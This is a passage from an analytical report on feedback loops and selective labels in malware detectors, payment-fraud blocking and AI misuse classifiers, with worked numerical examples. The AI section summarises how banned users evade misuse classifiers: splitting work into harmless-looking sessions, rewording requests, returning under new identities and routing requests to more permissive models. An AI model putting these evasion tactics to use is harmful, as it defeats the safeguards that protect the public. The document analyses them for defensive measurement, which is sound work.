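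They compared three settings. In the first, there were no attacks. In the second, simulated attackers added harmless code to the malware that the detector had caught that month, but retraining used only the original versions. In the third, attackers modified every malicious app, and the modified versions replaced the originals in retraining. Herzog and colleagues ran a variant of the third setting in which attackers kept modifying each app until the detector's confidence was also too high for the app to be selected for labelling.

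The table gives F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for some of the detectors under the strongest of the study's five attacks.

| Detector | No attacker | Attacked, originals in retraining | Attacked, modified apps in retraining | Attackers also avoid labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (linear model) | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| TIF (neural network) | 39.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
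| RAMDA (neural network) | 36.3 | 15.2 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| DRMD (neural network) | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| DeepSets | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Monthly retraining gave almost no protection when the new labels came only from unmodified apps. When modified apps entered the training data, DRMD and DeepSets recovered about three quarters of their original scores, while Drebin did not recover at all. Labeled examples of modified apps can therefore correct the feedback loop in some detectors but not in others.

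The difference may come from how much weight each detector gives to recent labels. DRMD trains on the newest 5,000 labels and DeepSets updates on only the 400 new ones, so modified apps make up much of their training data. Forgetting old records sped up the runaway in the urn model, but here it may speed up the correction because the new records include the detector's mistakes. Herzog and colleagues did not test this explanation.

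Malware that avoids the labelling process exploits selective labels, since experts never see the apps that the detector confidently gets wrong. This evasion hurt DeepSets but not DRMD. An operator could make it harder by choosing some of the 400 apps for labelling at random.

Herzog and colleagues designed MalSets so that adding code can never lower an app's malware score, which makes this kind of attack impossible. But this means harmless features can't count as evidence that an app is safe, and MalSets scores 9.7 points below DeepSets when nobody attacks. Whether the protection justifies this loss depends on how much malware attackers really disguise, which can't be estimated from the study because its attackers modify all of it. MalSets also doesn't protect against attackers who corrupt the training data, and the study left out attacks that remove or obscure code.

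The strongest attack assumes full knowledge of the detector, which few real attackers have. But even attackers who knew nothing about the detector and added harmless code at random got an average of 62% of previously detected malware past the detectors that lack MalSets' guarantee.

"No attacker" also means only that none was simulated. DeepSets scored 79.3 in the first half of 2022 but averaged 48.1 over the 30 test months, despite 400 new labels a month. The earlier score is inflated because Herzog and colleagues used those months to tune the detector. Even so, the drop suggests substantial drift in the real apps, some of which may come from developers adapting to real detectors.

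The labels have a related weakness. The study counts an app as malicious if at least two scanners on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, flag it. If a developer has tested a malicious app there until no scanner flags it, and none later does, the study counts it as harmless, so the measured drift would omit the most successful evasion.

### When a blocked payment loses its label

Malware detectors can flag a program without destroying the evidence, but blocking a card payment prevents the event that would have shown whether the payment was fraudulent. Companies usually learn about fraud from chargebacks, the reversals that follow when cardholders dispute payments. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the payments company blocks high-risk payments by default and records them as never sent to the card network, so they cannot lead to chargebacks whether or not they were fraudulent.

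Manapat's talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, given while he worked at Stripe, describes how blocking payments can make a retrained model worse. A company trains a model on nine months of payments, tests it on the next month and starts blocking. A year later it repeats the procedure with the same features and algorithm, and the new model is much worse. Manapat explains that the old model had blocked the payments it scored as most likely to be fraudulent, so the new one had few examples of them. People often blame adaptation by fraudsters, which he says does happen but doesn't explain such a dramatic decline. His mechanism would work even if fraudsters' behaviour didn't change, but he gives no measurements from Stripe to support it.

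The remedy is for the company to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block and record which ones turn out to be fraudulent. It then weights these outcomes as in the correction for unequal patrols, so if 5% go through, each one counts as 20 in training and evaluation.

Stripe's *How we built it* reports that roughly 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that Stripe's detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Suppose a company with those rates handles 10 million payments a month, its detector catches 8,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent payments, and cardholders dispute every fraudulent payment that goes through.

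| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high, normally blocked | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, let through at random | 400 | 500 |
| Estimate after weighting by 20 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Score low enough, always allowed | 2,000 | 9,980,000 |

The company cannot observe the outcomes in the top row, but the weighted estimate recovers them on average. It shows that the detector catches 80% of fraud and that only 44% of the payments it blocks are fraudulent. If the company blocked all 18,000, it would see only 2,000 frauds, and a model trained on the allowed payments would learn a fraud rate of 0.02% instead of 0.1%.

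If each admitted fraud costs £100, the experiment costs £40,000 a month. It also lets through 500 legitimate sales. If each of these earns £20 in profit, the net cost is £30,000. A smaller random share costs less but gives a less precise estimate:

| Share let through | Frauds admitted | Net monthly cost | Estimated share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | £30,000 | 80% ± 1.5 points |
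| 1% | 80 | £6,000 | 80% ± 3.5 points |
| 0.5% | 40 | £3,000 | 80% ± 5 points |

Here, 1% would probably be enough for a monthly accuracy check. Training a new model needs more, because 80 frauds may include few examples of any particular scheme. The company could combine several months, but then the oldest examples would be out of date.

Manapat recommends letting through more of the payments that score near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few of those with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. This yields more information for a fixed budget of fraud losses, but the weighted estimates become less reliable when some payments have such a small chance of being let through, as they do for rarely patrolled districts.

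Because the company logs each payment's chance of going through, it can also use the same data to estimate how a different threshold would perform before adopting it.

### Separating the detector's effect from other drift

The weights recover the outcomes of payments that people attempted while the detector was running. They can't recover attempts by fraudsters who gave up, moved to another company or changed their methods because of the detector. Manapat therefore goes too far in describing the weighted data as an approximation of the payments a company would see without any blocking.

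A detector's measured accuracy can therefore fall because blocking removed labels, because people adapted to the detector, or because fraud changed for unrelated reasons, such as a large theft of card numbers. Comparing weighted with unweighted results shows the effect of lost labels. Separating adaptation from unrelated change requires comparing groups that face different detectors. Gower-Winter and colleagues call the first performative drift and the second intrinsic drift.

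A payments company could train two detectors, A and B, that are equally accurate but rely on different signals. It would randomly assign each merchant to one detector, let through some payments that the detectors would otherwise block in both groups, and keep an unchanged copy of A. After six months, it would run that copy on both groups' payments. Suppose the copy's fraud detection rate has dropped by 12 percentage points among merchants that A protects and by 4 among merchants that B protects. The 4 points are mostly drift that would have happened anyway, and the extra 8 are the effect of deploying A instead of B.

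If fraudsters who target both groups use the same disguise everywhere, A also gets worse among B's merchants, and the company underestimates how much they adapt. Assigning whole countries or types of business instead of single merchants would reduce this problem but leave fewer groups to compare.

The problem is more serious for malware because a developer who has disguised a program to evade one detector can release the same version to everyone. An antivirus company could instead train several equally accurate detectors, randomly choose which to release, and run the others privately on the same programs. If the released detectors consistently lost accuracy faster than the private ones, the difference would measure adaptation by malware developers.

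Neither malware study makes this comparison. Saul and colleagues measured a real decline, but it has mixed causes. The attacks by Herzog and colleagues have a known cause, but the researchers chose how often and how skilfully attackers adapt. How much real drift detectors cause remains unknown.

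## Evidence on AI misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a model that flags or blocks prohibited use of an AI system. When it blocks a request, a reviewer can still read the text and judge whether it broke the rules, whereas no one finds out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Most of the missing labels are for requests the classifier lets through.

### How a ban becomes a label

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in May 2026 one of the company's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus better at spreading and at escaping the immune system. Staff reviewed the request, noticed that the work would take place at a military institute, and investigated further. They found a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Anthropic's Claude models from countries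 where the company doesn't offer them. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and began using the findings to improve its safeguards.

Producing that label required a block, a review, a decision to ban and a decision to reuse the case. Most cases presumably drop out at one of these steps. Anthropic also updated the classifiers built into Claude after analysing 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity. It banned more accounts than that over the same year, but chose these because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. The lessons therefore come from the best-documented of the detected cases.

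Nearly all of these records are discovered incidents. Scam victims rarely know which AI model wrote the messages, so few can report the misuse to the model's developer. Anthropic describes nine influence operations, seven of which it found through its own detection and investigations. It learned of the other two from tips, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group and one from OpenAI.

A ban also applies to an account or a group, while a classifier usually scores a single request or conversation. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was building software for attack drones, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic's policy in these weapons cases was to ban every account it could link to the group, so a classifier trained directly on bans would learn from eight accounts of harmless programming labelled as misuse. In two other cases, Anthropic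 banned researchers who used Claude to study toxins, but it did so because they evaded its regional restrictions, so those bans are poor evidence of whether the research was dangerous.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. The figure covers every policy, including the regional restrictions, so it doesn't measure misuse. It also leaves out users who got only a warning or a suspension. Figures on appeals give some indication of errors, and Anthropic published the same figures for the previous six months:

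| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

The success rate of appeals more than tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, that more honest users appealed, or that reviewers became more lenient. Appeals are selective labels too. If every unappealed ban was correct, about 0.4% of the bans in early 2026 were wrong. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans in total were wrong. The second figure is probably far too high, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. But an honest user who switches to another company instead of appealing stays in the record as a violator.

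### Training on examples written from a policy

A company can avoid training on bans by generating its own examples. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the process starts with a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests across the constitution's categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each one. Anthropic varies these examples and trains two classifiers on them. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

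*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly available classifier that checks requests, uses the same approach with about 1.26 million examples. Harmful requests make up 35% of them, and 48% are harmless requests close to a forbidden topic, which teach the classifier what not to block. The rest are ordinary requests.

Training on generated examples removes selective labels from the training set. Each example is generated to be either harmful or harmless, so every example has a label, and banning more people of a certain kind adds no examples of them. Labels can still be wrong, but the errors don't depend on whom the company investigated.

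Enforcement can still influence which examples exist. People decide what the constitution covers, and they tend to write rules about misuse they have heard of, so a kind of misuse that nobody has detected may never get a category. Anthropic uses findings from its investigations to improve its safeguards, and it announced new classifiers for explosives and weapons development in the same report that described six weapons cases.

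Some misuse is also hard to capture in a single training example. Anthropic describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, apparently for defence customers under sanctions. Each request looked mundane. To cover this case, a generator would have to label an ordinary supplier search as harmful, and a classifier trained on that example would block many honest businesses.

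Finally, the company still needs real traffic to set the score at which the classifier blocks a request. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set where 35% of requests are harmful, 98% of its flags are correct, but if only 0.1% of real requests are harmful, just 8% of its flags on real traffic are correct. Once the company adjusts the threshold using reviewed flags, the classifier again depends on enforcement data, even if its training examples were all synthetic.

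### What people do after enforcement

Synthetic data don't stop people from adapting to the deployed classifier. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case regained access to Claude within days of the ban, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic also attributes a large distillation campaign to the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

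Other users kept their accounts and tried to evade the safeguards by describing their work in more innocent terms or dividing it into pieces that looked harmless separately. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian developer of surveillance tools, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the developer split the work across smaller sessions.

There is also good evidence that safeguards displace misuse to other models. Researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when its safeguards degraded the results. They then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. The operator in the chikungunya case built software that automatically sent biology requests to more permissive models. In both cases,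 Anthropic would record fewer violations even though the work continued elsewhere.

People also change models for reasons other than enforcement. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) cites a report that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected its distillation campaign to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A better model had become available, so the switch may not have been a response to enforcement.

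There is less evidence about other companies. OpenAI told Anthropic about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after enforcement there, and the tip led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that was using Claude. The campaign might have moved to Claude after OpenAI acted, or it might have used both services all along. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google have reported distillation attacks on their own models, so a fall in such traffic at one company could mean that it has moved to another.

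These reports cover only cases that a company detected, and Anthropic warns that the ones it chose "aren't typical misuse". They leave out users who give up after a warning and users who return without being recognised. Anthropic (2025) had already reported that criminals continually look for ways around its safeguards. The reports show that some banned users return and some move elsewhere, but they can't show what share do either, or how much misuse the classifiers deter.

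### When flags fall and misuse doesn't

Suppose an AI service has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 misuse the model. Of these, 700 use pattern A, which the classifier detects 80% of the time, and 300 use pattern B, which it detects 10% of the time. If we assume for now that the classifier never flags an honest user, it flags 560 accounts using pattern A and 30 using pattern B, or 590 in total.

If 400 people then switch from A to B, the number of flags falls to 310. The classifier would also flag about 310 accounts if deterrence led 475 of the misusers to stop and the others kept the original mix of patterns.

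| | Before | 400 switch to pattern B | 475 stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers, A / B | 700 / 300 | 300 / 700 | 367 / 158 |
| Flags, A / B | 560 / 30 | 240 / 70 | 294 / 16 |
| Total flags | 590 | 310 | 310 |
| Pattern B's share of flags | 5% | 23% | 5% |
| Misusers without a flag | 410 | 690 | 215 |

A company that published only its total would report a 47% drop in both scenarios. The share of flags in pattern B distinguishes the two scenarios, but only if reviewers recognise the pattern and record it. Pattern B is hard to detect because it looks innocent, so reviewers may also dismiss some of those flags as false alarms. If they dismiss half of the 70 flags, pattern B's share of confirmed cases is 13% instead of 23%, and 35 misusers are labelled as honest users in the training data.

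### When retraining catches up

Retraining can correct the problem if the classifier detects at least some of pattern B. Suppose banned users return with new accounts, so there are always 1,000 misusers, and nobody changes pattern again. Suppose also that each monthly retraining doubles the detection rate for pattern B until it reaches 80%.

| Month after the switch | Detection rate for B | Total flags | Pattern B's share of flags |
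|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 310 | 23% |
| 2 | 20% | 380 | 37% |
| 3 | 40% | 520 | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 800 | 70% |

By the fourth month, the classifier works better than it did before the switch. Flags have risen 158% since the first month, which could look like a surge in misuse even though misuse hasn't changed.

The doubling is an assumption, and it is optimistic if the company stores unflagged accounts as honest ones. In the first month, the company would label 70 of the pattern B misusers correctly and 630 as honest. If 1,000 honest accounts also resemble pattern B, the retraining data would label 4% of such accounts as misusers, when the true figure is 41%. Retraining would then improve detection slowly, or not at all if 4% is below the threshold for a flag.

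If the detection rate for pattern B is zero, retraining cannot teach the classifier to detect it. The classifier flags 240 accounts every month, all in pattern A, and the new labels match what it already predicts. It is performatively stable for the same reason as the insurer's model that never received another phone claim. Detecting pattern B requires information from outside the loop, such as a tip, a random audit or synthetic examples from someone who suspects that the pattern exists.

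### Delayed and corrupted labels

Lee simulated an AI company whose labels arrive late and are often wrong. The simulation generates user sessions from their underlying causes, so accounts in the same campaign share infrastructure and respond to the company's actions. When the company suspends some of a campaign's accounts, a sophisticated attacker moves its work to the others. Lee built these responses into the simulation, so they aren't findings about real attackers.

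Each session has a true label and two imperfect ones. Investigators' labels are accurate but typically arrive 14 to 90 days late, and many never arrive. Operational labels, which come from suspensions, also contain false accusations, missed attacks and attacks recorded as the wrong type. Denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service, usually get a label within a day. Only 10% of distillation sessions ever get a label, after a median delay of about 90 days. Sessions without a confirmed attack count as benign.

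Lee trained one detector on the operational labels and tested it against all three kinds of label. AUPRC combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

| Labels used in the test | Sessions labelled as attacks | AUPRC | Attacks found when 1% of benign sessions raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.22% | 0.993 | 99% |
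| Investigators' | 0.70% | 0.609 | 80% |
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.313 | 38% |

The same detector looks nearly perfect or mediocre depending on which labels are used to score it. At the threshold in the bottom row, only 36% of its alarms match an operational label. Its score against the true labels implies that almost all the other alarms were also triggered by attacks. A company that trusted the operational labels would count those as false alarms, raise the threshold, and miss more attacks.

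The detector probably works so well despite such poor labels because of how Lee added the errors. Within each type of attack, whether an account gets a label doesn't depend on how well the attacker disguises it, so the detector can learn from the labelled attackers what the unlabelled ones look like. At a real company, the attackers without labels are disproportionately those who resemble honest users, as in pattern B. The 0.993 is therefore best treated as an upper limit. Lee also calls it optimistic because simulated data are cleaner than real data.

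Labeling delays matter even without false labels. Lee discarded all sessions after day 320 because many of the attacks among them had not been labeled yet. A company that did the same would train without its newest data. If the 400 people in the earlier example switched to a pattern that takes 90 days to confirm, the first monthly retrainings would include hardly any examples of it.

How a company turns scores into decisions also affects its future labels. Lee's detector ranked distillation sessions well, but when each session was assigned its single most likely type, almost none were labeled distillation, because about 97% of sessions were benign. The F1 score for distillation was 0. Setting a separate threshold for each type and requiring near-certainty before labeling a session benign raised the score to 0.65 without changing the model. If a company used the first rule and investigated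 only the sessions its detector flagged, it would collect almost no new distillation labels.

Lee trained the detector once and didn't let its decisions affect later labels, so the experiment tests label quality but not the feedback loop.

### The price of a random audit

In the two-pattern example, a random audit of unflagged accounts would reveal the 690 misusers whom the classifier misses after the switch. But misuse is so rare that the audit has to be large:

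| Share of unflagged accounts reviewed | Accounts reviewed | Misusers found before the switch | After 400 switch to pattern B | If 475 stop instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 10% | about 10,000 | 41 | 69 | 22 |

With a 1% sample, chance could easily produce the difference between 4 and 7. The second audit would find no more misusers than the first about a quarter of the time, even though the number of undetected misusers had risen by two thirds. With a 10% sample, the difference between 41 and 69 is clear.

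The smaller audit is more useful for telling whether evasion or deterrence caused flags to fall to 310. It would find five or more misusers about 82% of the time if people had switched patterns and 7% of the time if they had stopped. But the company needs the original detection rates to calculate that deterrence would leave about 215 undetected misusers, and it can only learn those rates from an earlier audit.

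If a review takes 15 minutes and costs £10, the 10% audit takes about 2,500 hours and costs about £99,000. Before the switch, the audit costs about £2,400 for each misuser found, compared with £10 for each one found by reviewing flags. Reviewers would also read the conversations of 9,900 honest users, some of whom will have written about their health, relationships or employer's secrets. An AI model could read the conversations first to limit the intrusion, but it would also miss pattern B if it had the same blind spots as the classifier. Human reviewers can miss pattern B too, and the figures above are calculated as if they never do.

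A company could repeat the 1% audit every month. Over a year, it would find about 49 misusers at the old level and 83 at the new one. That is enough to see the difference, but a year is too long if people change patterns every few months.

Sampling some accounts more heavily takes less reviewing. Banned users often return under new identities, so suppose that 10,000 of the unflagged accounts are less than a month old and contain 60% of the undetected misusers. Reviewing a random 1,000 of those would find about 25 misusers before the switch and 41 after it, with roughly as much work as the 1% audit. The company would still need to review some older accounts, partly because attackers also use stolen credentials. Anthropic describes one attacker whose use of stolen keys blended into the legitimate owners' traffic.

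Anthropic has agreed not to keep data from certain business customers, so no audit can include their accounts. Users of the platform in the chikungunya case continued to reach Claude through such customers after the bans. Weighting can't correct for these accounts because they have no chance of being searched. Anthropic argues that AI companies need to retain at least some data to identify misuse in biology.

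Payment companies let through a random share of the transactions they would otherwise block, to test whether those transactions were really fraudulent. This wouldn't be a substitute for AI misuse classifiers, because the main uncertainty is about the cases they allowed. Deliberately answering a random share of requests for help with weapons would also be indefensible.

Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search was targeted, it can't be used to estimate how common misuse is or how much of it the classifiers miss. None of the company documents described above measures the whole loop, from a classifier's flags through retraining to how users respond and what the next version misses. Outsiders would need data to measure it, and Lee knows of no public dataset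 of real AI use labelled for misuse. Lee gives three reasons companies are unlikely to release one: it would reveal how much misuse got through, create legal risks and show attackers which behaviour detectors recognise.

### Researchers who leave or get verified access

Honest users respond to classifiers too. Their requests can look like misuse, as when security researchers ask about malware or virologists ask about dangerous viruses. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It adds that other AI companies have taken similar steps with their models' biological capabilities.

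Moving researchers to a separate service changes the population that the general classifier learns from. Suppose 2,000 security researchers make requests that resemble pattern A, which the 700 misusers also use. This example drops the earlier assumption of no false flags, so the classifier flags 20% of the researchers as well as 80% of the misusers. Then 1,500 of the researchers get verified access to the separate service.

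| | Before | After 1,500 researchers move |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers / misusers making such requests | 2,000 / 700 | 500 / 700 |
| Flags on researchers / misusers | 400 / 560 | 100 / 560 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 58% | 85% |
| Misusers' share of people making such requests | 26% | 58% |

The flags become much more accurate although neither the classifier nor the amount of misuse has changed. If the company retrains on the new data, the model learns to treat such requests as more than twice as suspicious as before. It will probably flag more of the remaining 500 researchers, and some of them will leave, making the requests look even more suspicious. This loop reinforces itself even though each prediction is accurate for the people who remain. It harms researchers who can't easily get verified, such as students and people without an institution.

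The same thing happens if frustrated researchers leave without getting verified access. As in Harcourt's argument about profiling, the result depends on who responds most to being blocked. A researcher with other tools may leave after two wrongful blocks, while a determined attacker opens another account.

Identity checks can also mislabel honest users. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. A user who won't share a passport then has the same record as one who submits a fake one, much as taxpayers who never answered a letter were counted as non-compliant.

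Verified users also need monitoring. Anthropic reports that criminal groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. If the company loosens its classifier for verified accounts and rarely reviews them, it will find little misuse there whether or not any occurs. It could check for missed misuse by auditing verified accounts at random. This would take less work and be easier to justify than auditing everyone, because the group is small and its members could agree to reviews when they apply.
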